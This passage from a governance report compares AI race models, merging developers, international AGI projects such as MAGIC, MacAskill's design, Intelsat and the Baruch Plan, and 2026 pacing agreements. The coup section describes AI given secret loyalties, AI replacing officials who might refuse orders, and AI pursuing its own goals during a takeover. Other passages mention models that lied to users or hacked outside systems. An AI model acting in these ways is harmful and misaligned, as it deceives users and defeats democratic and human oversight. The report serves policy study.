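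The merger's purpose also affects how China would interpret it. China's government has shown little sign of organising the country to reach AGI first. If Washington merged its AI developers and spent trillions of dollars on a single project, Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that AGI mattered more than they had thought and that the United States meant to use it to dominate them. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race between the two countries. They admit they could be wrong if China lacks the chips to respond, which is a serious possibility given the sevenfold American advantage in computing power.

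### How much extra enmity would cancel the benefit

The formula that Armstrong and colleagues derived in 2013, *s*\* = *μ*/(*ne*), can be used to compare how fewer rivals (*n*) and greater enmity (*e*) affect the safety level each rival chooses (*s*\*). With *μ* at 1 and enmity at 0.4, five firms, three American and two Chinese, would each choose a safety level of 1/(5 × 0.4), or 0.5. If each country merged its firms and enmity stayed at 0.4, the formula would give 1.25, which means complete safety because the maximum is 1. If the mergers raised enmity to 1, the two national projects would each choose 1/(2 × 1), or 0.5, the same level as the five firms.

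China might not merge its firms. The last column of the table shows the result if only the American ones combine, leaving three developers.

| Enmity after the merger | Safety with two national projects | Safety with one American project and two Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

In this example, two national projects never do worse than the five firms, because the model caps enmity at 1. Merging only the American developers makes matters worse once enmity passes about 0.67. The example is only an illustration, because nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing, and the formula treats every developer as equally likely to win.

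When capabilities are public in the model, the limit on the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity. A merger that made the American lead 50% longer but doubled enmity would lower that limit by a quarter. Aschenbrenner focuses on the lead, but a government that followed his argument would need to watch enmity just as closely.

### One target for spies or several

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more attractive target. One commenter thought that separate companies would be only as secure as the weakest of them, and used made-up figures to illustrate this. In the example, a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three companies, the thief has to divide its efforts and has a 33% chance against each, but the chance that at least one theft succeeds is about 70% (1 − 0.67³).

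To match the single project, each of the three companies would have to reduce the thief's chance of success to about 21%. The gap would be smaller if the attempts were not independent. If the companies use similar software, for example, a trick that fails against one will probably fail against the others.

Davidson and Hadshar's side answered that the companies only need to be secure enough, and expected that the American government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard. A national project could also employ more people than the companies it replaced, and any of them might leak secrets or spy. In their example, three companies with 100 employees each become a project with 1,000. Military guards and strict secrecy did not keep Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project.

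They conclude that a merger would protect models better against weaker thieves than against China. Better defences would stop many criminal groups and small states, but China has the skill to keep trying, and a national project would give it a stronger motive. Another commenter disputed the motive, arguing that a model of a given capability is worth the same to a thief regardless of who built it. That is true of the model itself, but the decision to centralise could still persuade China that such models are worth stealing.

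### Whether fewer projects mean fewer gambles

In the longest exchange in the comments, one commenter argued that having more projects would add risk even if nobody hurried, because each might build an AGI that turns against its makers. If each project has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of a disaster is 5% with one project and about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) with five. The commenter assumed that a single hostile AI could do more harm than several well-behaved ones could prevent, as a terrorist needs to succeed only once.

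The reply was that one good project might save the rest. It could share a reliable method of making AI safe, publish convincing evidence that ordinary training produces dangerous AI, or show that careful development can also make money. The commenter gave these achievements a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, but doubted that a company would share its most valuable secrets with competitors.

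Both arguments depend on the projects being different. Companies that hire from the same pool and use the same methods will probably make the same mistakes, so five of them may be less than five times as dangerous as one, and have less than five times the chance of finding a solution. A single project also takes a new risk with each generation of increasingly powerful AI it trains, so a merger reduces the number of risks taken only if the merged project trains fewer dangerous models than the separate companies would have.

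The discussion continued into 2025. By then, companies had released models that lied to users, and customers had kept using them. One of the article's two authors had become more worried about racing, and wrote that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six. On that view, a government should encourage some mergers, but not one that would leave only a single project.

### Rivalry inside a single project

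Putting researchers under one authority doesn't stop them competing. The American government controlled all nuclear weapons design in the country after the Second World War, yet in 1952 it opened a second laboratory, at Livermore in California, to compete with Los Alamos in New Mexico. Edward Teller had complained that Los Alamos was not pursuing the hydrogen bomb hard enough. A committee of scientific advisers under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, had opposed a second laboratory, but the Air Force wanted one.

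The two laboratories then competed to design warheads for the armed forces. Livermore's first tests failed badly, but it responded with bolder designs and won the job of making a small warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile, which entered service in 1960. In 1966 officials believed that about three-quarters of the warheads of one version would not work, because of a fault in a device intended to prevent accidental explosions. An ambitious laboratory with no competitor might have made the same mistake, so we can't conclude that rivalry caused it. One benefit of the rivalry was that each laboratory had the expertise to check the other's designs. The government came to rely on those reviews after it stopped nuclear testing in 1992.

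Competition more obviously damaged the Soviet Union's attempt to land on the moon. The state owned the whole programme, but its design bureaus fought for money and political favour. Sergei Korolev's bureau was designing a giant rocket called the N1. Vladimir Chelomei, who employed Khrushchev's son, promoted his own rockets, and Mikhail Yangel's bureau proposed another. Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, quarrelled with Korolev over fuel and would not build the engines he wanted, so Korolev had to turn to a bureau that mainly made aircraft engines.

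Central ownership did not give the Soviet Union a single plan for reaching the moon. Soviet leaders did not approve a moon landing until August 1964, three years after the United States had committed itself to one, and even then they split the work, giving the landing to Korolev and a flight around the moon to Chelomei. To save time and money, the N1 rocket's designers never fired its complete first stage of 30 engines on the ground. Domestic rivalry was only one reason for the haste, because the programme was also short of money and racing the Americans. All four N1 launches failed between 1969 and 1972. In 1974 Glushko took over Korolev's old bureau and stopped work on the rocket.

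An AI project would start with similar divisions. Many of its senior researchers would come from companies that exist because their founders distrusted each other, and Altman, Musk and Amodei might each expect to lead it. Researchers who disagreed with the leadership could no longer leave to start a competitor, so teams would fight within the project over chips and over whose method to use for the next model. A team that reported a danger in its own work might lose those fights.

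Rivalry between teams should still be milder than rivalry between companies. A team that loses keeps its salaries and a share of the credit, which has the same effect as lower enmity. The government also gains the authority to stop all the teams. When the United States and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in 1958, Los Alamos and Livermore both had to comply, and neither carried out a full test for almost three years. But merging developers also creates an official institution whose experts can lobby against a halt, just as Teller campaigned against making the test ban permanent.

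### Control of the only advanced AI

The person who can stop the project can also use it, and Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden described in *AI-enabled coups* how a small group might seize power with AI. People who try to overthrow a government, or to stay in office illegally, have always needed soldiers to obey their orders and officials to run the country, and any of these people may refuse. If a plot needs ten people and each has a 70% chance of going along with it, the chance that all ten do is less than 3%. If AI systems that never refuse replace eight of the ten, the chance rises to 49%.

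A president could use AI systems openly trained to obey the president regardless of the law. The head of a project could give its systems a secret loyalty, a hidden bias towards that person's interests, and supply them to the army and the civil service. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

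A merger would make each of these easier. Competing companies have to sell models close to their best, which gives many people access to them. A single project could keep its best models private without losing customers to a rival, so fewer outside experts would be able to discover a secret loyalty. The project would also work more closely with the president than several companies could, because the president would not have to divide limited time among them. Davidson and Hadshar mention that competition can also help hide a secret loyalty, because a fierce race gives the head of a company an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal it.

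Aschenbrenner cites the danger of a coup as a reason for a national project. He thinks the chief executive of a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that democracies solved this problem long ago by putting the strongest weapons under elected leaders, courts and laws. He points out that the American armed forces could already seize power but don't, which he attributes partly to generals refusing illegal orders.

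That reason is much weaker for an army of AI systems. Aschenbrenner himself notes that a chief executive would not need the cooperation of a company's staff, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. The same would be true of a government project. The laws and courts would still exist, but fewer people would be able to refuse an illegal order.

A coup could also leave no human in control. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily have people supervise the systems while they did so. If the systems had goals of their own, the plotters would have made it easier for them to pursue those goals. A coup and a loss of control over AI, which Katzke and Futerman treated as separate dangers of a race between states, would then happen together.

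Davidson and Hadshar think it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad. They tentatively guess that it would probably be bad, because it would concentrate power. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI acting against its developers at below 10%, and one commenter objected that their conclusion depends on that low figure. For example, a merger might cut the risk of losing control by a quarter while doubling the risk of a coup from 4% to 8%. If the risk of losing control starts at 10%, it falls by 2.5 percentage points, which is less than the four-point rise in the risk of a coup. It would fall by 7.5 points if it started at 30%, which is more than that rise. Davidson and Hadshar would also dispute the assumption that a merger would cut the risk of losing control by a quarter, because they do not expect it to reduce that risk by much if it makes China race harder.

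### Checks on a national project

Supporters of a merger have suggested ways to limit the project's power. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to approve the spending and the Senate to confirm the key officials, unlike the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret even from the vice president. Davidson and Hadshar consider requiring the project to publish its capabilities and safety assessments, and banning it from lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in the media. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, so the public would still have good AI at reasonable prices.

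These rules would restrain a national project only if an official, a judge or a legislator made it obey them. A company, by contrast, loses money to its rivals as soon as it stops selling good models, without any enforcement. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop the project from ignoring its restrictions once it had enormous power, and they had seen no plan with a convincing answer. The Senate can refuse to confirm a director before the project has built anything dangerous, but it would be in a much weaker position against a director who already controlled the most capable AI in the world.

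The most developed proposal would limit the project to pre-training models, testing them for catastrophic risks and doing only the further training that this work required. More than five private companies would then adapt the models to particular uses, sell them and check the safety of each use. Because only the project could increase the scale of pre-training, American companies could not race each other to train ever larger models. The project could not charge monopoly prices or spend profits on politics, because it would sell nothing to the public.

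The limit is less strict than it sounds, because the permitted further training includes making AI agents that do AI research, the capability that could turn a small lead into a decisive one. The project would have the most important systems before anyone else, and its staff would know how to train them for other purposes. It could also hide a loyalty in a model that every company passed on to its customers. The companies would be studying the model closely and might discover the loyalty, but only if the project gave them enough access.

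The domestic race would not end entirely, either. Much of the improvement in models now comes from training done after pre-training, including the training that taught models such as o3 to reason at length. The companies would still compete at that stage, and the fastest might still release a dangerous system. They would all start from a shared model, though, which would limit how far ahead any of them could get.

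The hardest part to settle is how the companies would get access to the project's models. If they receive copies of each model, the project can't take them back, and the companies can test whether it is telling the truth about what it has built. But thieves would then have at least half a dozen places to steal the model from, which gives up much of the security that Aschenbrenner wanted from a merger. If the companies can only use the models on the project's own computers, the models are easier to protect, but the project can cut off any company that asks awkward questions. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a compromise for a race between separate companies, in which the leader must sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. A national project could follow the same rule, which would expose only its older models to theft but would also prevent the companies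 from inspecting its best model, the one most useful for a coup.

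## Building advanced AI in a joint international project

A national project would leave China outside and give it a new reason to fear the winner. Several states could instead build advanced AI together and each own a share of what the project produced. Each partner would keep its share no matter which country's researchers made the breakthrough, so it would have little reason to race the others.

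The 2013 race model gives a rough idea of how much of the prize the winner would have to share. With two developers, and *μ* and enmity both at 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. Suppose the winner must give the loser a quarter of the prize, so that a safe win is worth 0.75 and a rival's safe win 0.25. As before, each developer cuts its safety *s* until the gain from winning more often equals the loss from making its wins riskier. Winning is now worth only 0.5*s* more than losing, so the gain and loss are equal when 0.5*s* = 0.5 × 0.75, and each developer chooses 0.75. If the loser gets a third of the prize, both choose complete safety. If it gets only a tenth, they choose 0.56, which is hardly safer than with no sharing.

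Separate developers could promise to share like this, but a winner that dominated everyone could break its promise. A joint project is meant to give the partners some control over the AI before anyone has won. They need that control as well as a share of the profits, because a state that receives a quarter of the money may still fear an army of AI systems that obeys someone else.

### Who would join and who would decide

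The strictest design includes China. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Nobody else could lawfully train a model with more than a set amount of computing power; they suggested 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training). Governments would make cloud-computing companies block larger training runs and later restrict the supply of chips. *Taking control* (2023) explains that this cap would let MAGIC study how to control powerful AI without getting locked into a race. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and make them more capable only after proving them safe.

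Hausenloy and his co-authors thought that the United States and China could jointly champion the project, which might be based at a neutral site such as Singapore. Many states would join the ban, but only vetted scientists would see the most advanced research. They left open how to persuade governments to agree, though they suggested that the United States and a few others could start with national bans.

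In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill sets out a design he considers more acceptable to the US government. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. China would not be a founder, because MacAskill assumes the United States would refuse, but it could buy a stake later. He leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make it easier for China to join.

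| | MAGIC | MacAskill's design |
|---|---|---|
| China | Possible co-leader | May join later as a minority investor |
| Votes | No rule proposed | 52% for the United States |
| Models | Stay in one isolated, highly secure facility | The project owns them, and founders hold parts of the key |
| Computers | One neutral site, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
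| Outside development | Illegal above 10^24 operations | Members need permission above 10^27 operations |

Both designs allow for changing the threshold, which would have to be updated often because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

A third idea is a "CERN for AI", a phrase some people use for a joint project to build AGI and others for a laboratory that would study only AI safety. CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European states share particle accelerators that none of them wanted to pay for alone. As Hausenloy and colleagues point out, CERN controls access to its field's most important machine because nobody else has one. Companies already own the machines that train frontier AI, so a shared laboratory would not end the race unless it came with a ban on outside development or took over the companies' work. Otherwise it would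 add another developer or, if it studied only safety, leave the number of developers unchanged.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is a more encouraging precedent in one respect, because its members include the United States, China and Russia. But few people expect the first country with a working fusion reactor to dominate the others. Besides sharing costs, as ITER's members do, partners in an AI project would have to share control of a technology that could give some of them power over the rest.

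### The satellite precedent

MacAskill's preferred model is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes its history. In the early 1960s the United States could have built the network alone, but it chose to share ownership because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries.

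Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, and two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement setting up Intelsat. Votes depended on telephone traffic, so the United States began with about 60%, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed the support of partners with another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay those decisions but not block them. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969.

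Intelsat is good evidence that allies will invest in a project one of them dominates, and that such a project can work quickly, but poor evidence that a joint project can end a race between enemies. The American government kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would stall them, and the Soviet Union launched its own, much smaller network in 1971. Armed forces built separate satellite systems for secret communications. An AI project with the same exclusions would leave out the rival and the military uses that governments fear most.

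### The Baruch Plan

The closest a country has come to sharing a dangerous technology with an enemy was in 1946, when the United States, which had the only atomic bombs, offered to hand them over eventually to an international authority. The idea came from consultants to the State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer. They thought that inspectors could not make national nuclear programmes safe, so an Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself. It would spread its plants among countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

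President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch argued that giving the Authority a legal monopoly on running dangerous plants would make cheating easier to spot, because anyone else's plant would be a clear warning. The Authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives, because it could recognise misuse only if it knew more than anyone else.

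Baruch added a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He wanted the five great powers to give up their right to veto UN Security Council action in atomic matters. Critics, including the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought the veto was pointless to argue over, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not it cast a veto.

The argument over who would disarm first was harder to resolve. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. An early step was a survey of the world's uranium, which would reveal Soviet deposits. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding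 whether to continue the game (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days after Baruch's speech. Every country would ban atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. The Americans refused, partly because they were sending their soldiers home and relied on the bomb to deter the larger Soviet army in Europe.

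On 30 December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Australian Delegation, United Nations, 1946). The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could veto, so it went no further.

Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council, but he also wanted to deprive the United States of any political advantage from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*,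 another Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside control.

Many Americans did not want an agreement either. General Groves told colleagues that the Soviet Union would need another ten or twenty years to build a bomb, and the secretary of state, James Byrnes, regarded the American monopoly as a trump card, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

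### Which obstacles remain

The dispute over who goes first might be easier to settle for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so any schedule exposed one of them. Today both the United States and China have advanced developers, and each could place its best models and some of its chips under joint control on the same day. Zaidi and Dafoe think that more equal power would have made a nuclear bargain easier to find. But the United States still has about seven times as much computing power as China, so it would be giving up more.

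Letting outsiders in would be just as hard. The United States would have learned where to bomb Soviet plants from any inspections thorough enough to reassure it. Similarly, a visitor who learns how a rival trains its AI models also learns how to copy them.

Some differences make AI harder to share than nuclear technology was in 1946. Private companies had little at stake in nuclear technology then, whereas today's AI developers have a lot at stake. A nuclear power gains little from more bombs once it is sure it could retaliate after an attack, but there is no obvious level at which more capable AI stops being useful. Everyone in 1946 had also seen what happened to Hiroshima, while the break-in at Hugging Face was a real warning but killed nobody.

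Zaidi and Dafoe also thought in 2021 that the great powers were less hostile to each other than in 1946 and knew more about each other. The claim about hostility looks weaker now that the United States has banned the sale of advanced chips to China.

The Baruch Plan's failure does not prove that international control is impossible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers tend to treat the plan as a warning, though Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the consultants' original idea for AI in 2024. The plan got as far as it did because people were frightened and a terrible war had just ended. A frightening enough AI accident might create a similar opening, which is why MacAskill is designing a project now, while governments show little interest in one.

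### Dividing control between unequal partners

Each partner has to expect more from the project than from racing. Suppose the United States and China are competing for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. A joint project with a 10% chance of disaster would be worth 90 on average, to be shared between them. If a race has a 40% chance of disaster and both agree that the United States would win 70% of the time, the United States expects 0.6 × 70, or 42, from racing, so it should accept any share of the project above 42/90, or about 47%. China expects 0.6 × 30, or 18, and should accept any share above 20%.

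| Chance of disaster in a race | American estimate of its chance of winning | Chinese estimate of its chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 30% | 47% | 20% |
| 40% | 90% | 50% | 60% | 33% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

In the second row, both countries are too optimistic, but they can still agree because avoiding a disaster leaves more to divide. In the last row, they see no extra danger in racing, and they cannot agree because their demands add up to 140% of what there is to divide. A joint project therefore depends on governments fearing the race itself. The stronger partner's confidence that it would win can be as much of an obstacle as its hostility.

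MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the equity and votes, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Investors could buy 23%, though companies would get no votes. The remaining 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. Half of that would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China would automatically receive about 0.9%, far too little to make losing the race more acceptable to it. The offer would matter to China only if it could also buy a large stake and trust the project's promise not to violate its sovereignty.

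The United States would insist on votes that reflected its power. *Lit review of some international organisations* notes that the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting. Forethought argues that the weights would also have to be fixed, because a country with AGI might be able to increase its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and outvote the others.

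Under MacAskill's rules, the United States could make most decisions alone. Choosing a company to build the AI, setting the AI's basic values, releasing it or punishing a member would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four allied founders could block these decisions. The founders' rule protects allies more than the voting threshold does, because the United States could reach two-thirds alone if companies bought all the equity on sale. It would then have 52 of the 77 percentage points that carried votes.

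Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions. The allies would have to approve a general safety policy, but if that policy left room for judgement, the United States could decide by itself whether to proceed.

Intelsat's weaker members accepted American control partly because they knew it would end. European governments could wait because they expected to catch up in satellites. The final agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%. MacAskill also proposes interim rules, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But superintelligence might be developed during the interim period. A state that controlled it might no longer need to renegotiate, and European governments could not count on catching up with AI that improves itself.

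MacAskill therefore adds technical barriers. The project would encrypt its models and divide the key, so that nobody could unlock them without six of the nine founders. This would protect a stored copy, but a model has to be unlocked to run, and half the computers would be in the United States. All the founders would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If each could do this alone and had a 1% chance a year of doing it by mistake or in anger, the chance of a shutdown would be almost 9% a year. The footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* offer an alternative, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

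### When a member leaves with what it has learned

Baruch estimated that a country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but perhaps only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants. His plan would have put such plants in several countries. A project that shares a technology to prevent a race can therefore also make a race easier to restart. This is the problem of breakout, in which a member leaves the agreement or secretly breaks it to race ahead.

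Sharing knowledge with a weaker partner raises the share it needs to stay in the project. In the first row of the table, China would stay for a 25% share, because 25% of 90 is 22.5 and racing is worth only 18. If it then learned enough from the project to raise its chance of winning a race from 30% to 45%, racing would be worth 0.6 × 45, or 27, and China would leave unless its share rose to 30%.

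The partner that contributes more computing power may be more dangerous, because it would lose less speed by breaking out of the project. If the United States and China pooled their computing power in the ratio of seven to one, the United States would contribute 87.5%. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power when labour stays the same, as Cotra's calculation assumes, an American breakout would run at 94% of the project's speed and a Chinese one at 35%. If only half of the computers were in the United States, and it could seize only those, its speed would fall to 71%. The location of the computers could therefore restrain the United States more than its share of the votes would. MacAskill designed his key-sharing and switches mainly to stop an American takeover.

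A project could also limit what its members learn. Hausenloy and colleagues propose dividing scientists into separate groups, monitoring their lives and stopping them from doing similar work after they leave. Even safety research would need vetting, because a method that gets the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest models much more powerful. But a government whose scientists cannot see the whole project also cannot tell whether another member is taking it over. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that key ideas would leak anyway, even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind.

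Penalties could discourage countries from leaving the project. Under MacAskill's plan, a country that trained frontier models without permission would lose the benefits of membership and all AI-related trade with members. This threat is strong against a small country that needs chips. It is weaker against China, which already faces chip controls, and weakest against the United States, whose departure would take away most of the project's money and expertise.

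### Slower, less accountable or more dangerous

A project with many governments could be slow to act. The fusion project ITER requires unanimity on many issues and is years behind its original schedule. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues, however, that allies need a say in only a few decisions, with the United States running the project day to day. Delays would matter little if every serious rival belonged to the project, but if China stayed outside, they would use up the members' lead.

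The project might also arrive too late. Intelsat needed two years from the American law to the signing of its interim agreement, even with the advantage of a small group of friendly countries. Negotiations that began now and took as long would end in late 2028, too late if Lifland and colleagues are right that AIs will be working as researchers in 2027. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes letting companies build AGI while encouraging people around the world to buy their shares. This would be quicker and spread the profits. But ordinary shareholders could not stop a government from taking over a company on its territory, and several companies would still be competing.

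MacAskill's project could speed up the development it is meant to control. He wants it to fund training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down at the dangerous moment. He would accept earlier AGI in return for more control over it. Supporters of a national project make the same bet, and it has the same weaknesses.

A coalition without China would remove few more competitors than an American merger would, because most frontier developers outside the United States are Chinese. It would control nearly all the equipment for making advanced chips and could cut China off more completely than the United States can alone. Chinese leaders might see it as a national project with more members. A coalition could promise outsiders a share of the benefits, and it might keep that promise more reliably than a single government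 would, since the partners would have to agree before expelling anyone. But the great advantage of a joint project over a national one is lower enmity between the United States and China, and that depends on China receiving enough of the benefits and enough control to prefer joining to racing.

Voters could not dismiss the board of an international project, and whoever controlled the project might use its AI to seize power. Forethought argues that several governments would watch one another and demand checks, since each would fear domination by the rest. It prefers democracies as members, partly because of a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army could be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The survey covered citizens, not the leaders who would run the project. A coalition would also be harder to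 restrain from outside than a US project, because countries that could have threatened to withhold chip-making machines from the United States would be its partners.

A monopoly would lose the variety of separate research groups, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that this variety might speed up progress on safety. They suggest a small network of laboratories with independent scientific leadership, though this would be harder to secure. Another proposal in Forethought's series would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and leave companies free to develop the rest. That could win over some of the industry if developers can train a model to be good at forecasting or medicine without also making it a good AI researcher, but nobody knows yet whether they can.

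MacAskill himself has become less sure that a joint project is a good idea. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving itself will have modest effects, and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Both views weaken the case for a monopoly. If he is wrong about either, the case is stronger, but governments would have less time to create the monopoly.

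## Agreements to slow down between separate developers

An agreement between separate developers is more modest than a joint project, which would give rivals a share in a single developer. Each party keeps its own models, staff and profits, and promises only to limit how fast or how far it develops AI. The parties remain rivals, so each needs a way to check whether the others are keeping their promises and a reason to keep its own.

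Agreements to slow down need a limit that can be measured, a way to check compliance, a response to cheating, and terms that the weaker side prefers to racing. Better checking can partly make up for weaker penalties. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains 1 by racing whatever its rival does. A penalty of 4 deters racing if inspectors would catch it more than a quarter of the time, while a penalty of 2 deters it only if they would catch it more than half the time.

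### What companies and governments did in 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July could not bind their employers, so their statement did not require any company to slow down. It may still have made an agreement easier to reach, because a company whose own staff publicly support pacing looks less likely to race regardless of what its competitors do.

Amodei used the same phrase for the goal of his three-step plan in September. In the first step, which Anthropic took by itself, evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether a company was following its safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. This step does not slow anyone down, but it would let others check a later promise to slow down. Only the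 later steps would limit speed, and they need other companies and governments to agree.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about models that can do these things. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet, which would leave little time for negotiation.

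Later in September, around a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and went on building nuclear weapons for decades.

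On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start", while David Sacks, now advising Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

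The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and no Chinese company signed it. It also relies heavily on companies policing themselves, and outside evaluators can act on an internal safety warning only if someone passes it on. Basu noted that, on the day the companies signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

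In November Amodei proposed turning his plan into law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken what Amodei called first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily.

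| Step | Who committed | Common limit on speed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | Employees, for themselves | None | None |
| Amodei's September plan | Anthropic, to evaluators only | Proposed for later | None |
| US–China hotline | Two governments | None | None |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | None | None |
| Amodei's November principles | Anthropic, to first steps only | Proposed as law | None until a law passes |

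Developers would have had to decide what a common limit should measure before they could agree to one. The two leading companies began arguing about this in public at the end of November.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the developer rewards good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and developers average this over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it about 41% would have a loss of 0.90. Perplexity expresses the same measurement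 as *e* raised to the power of the loss.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this number to compare developers and set shared safety standards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published OpenAI's own losses, although he recognised that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. He expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his suggestion that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning that models write out. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

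Loss is useful because a developer can measure it without knowing which abilities to test for, and Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would not account for.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

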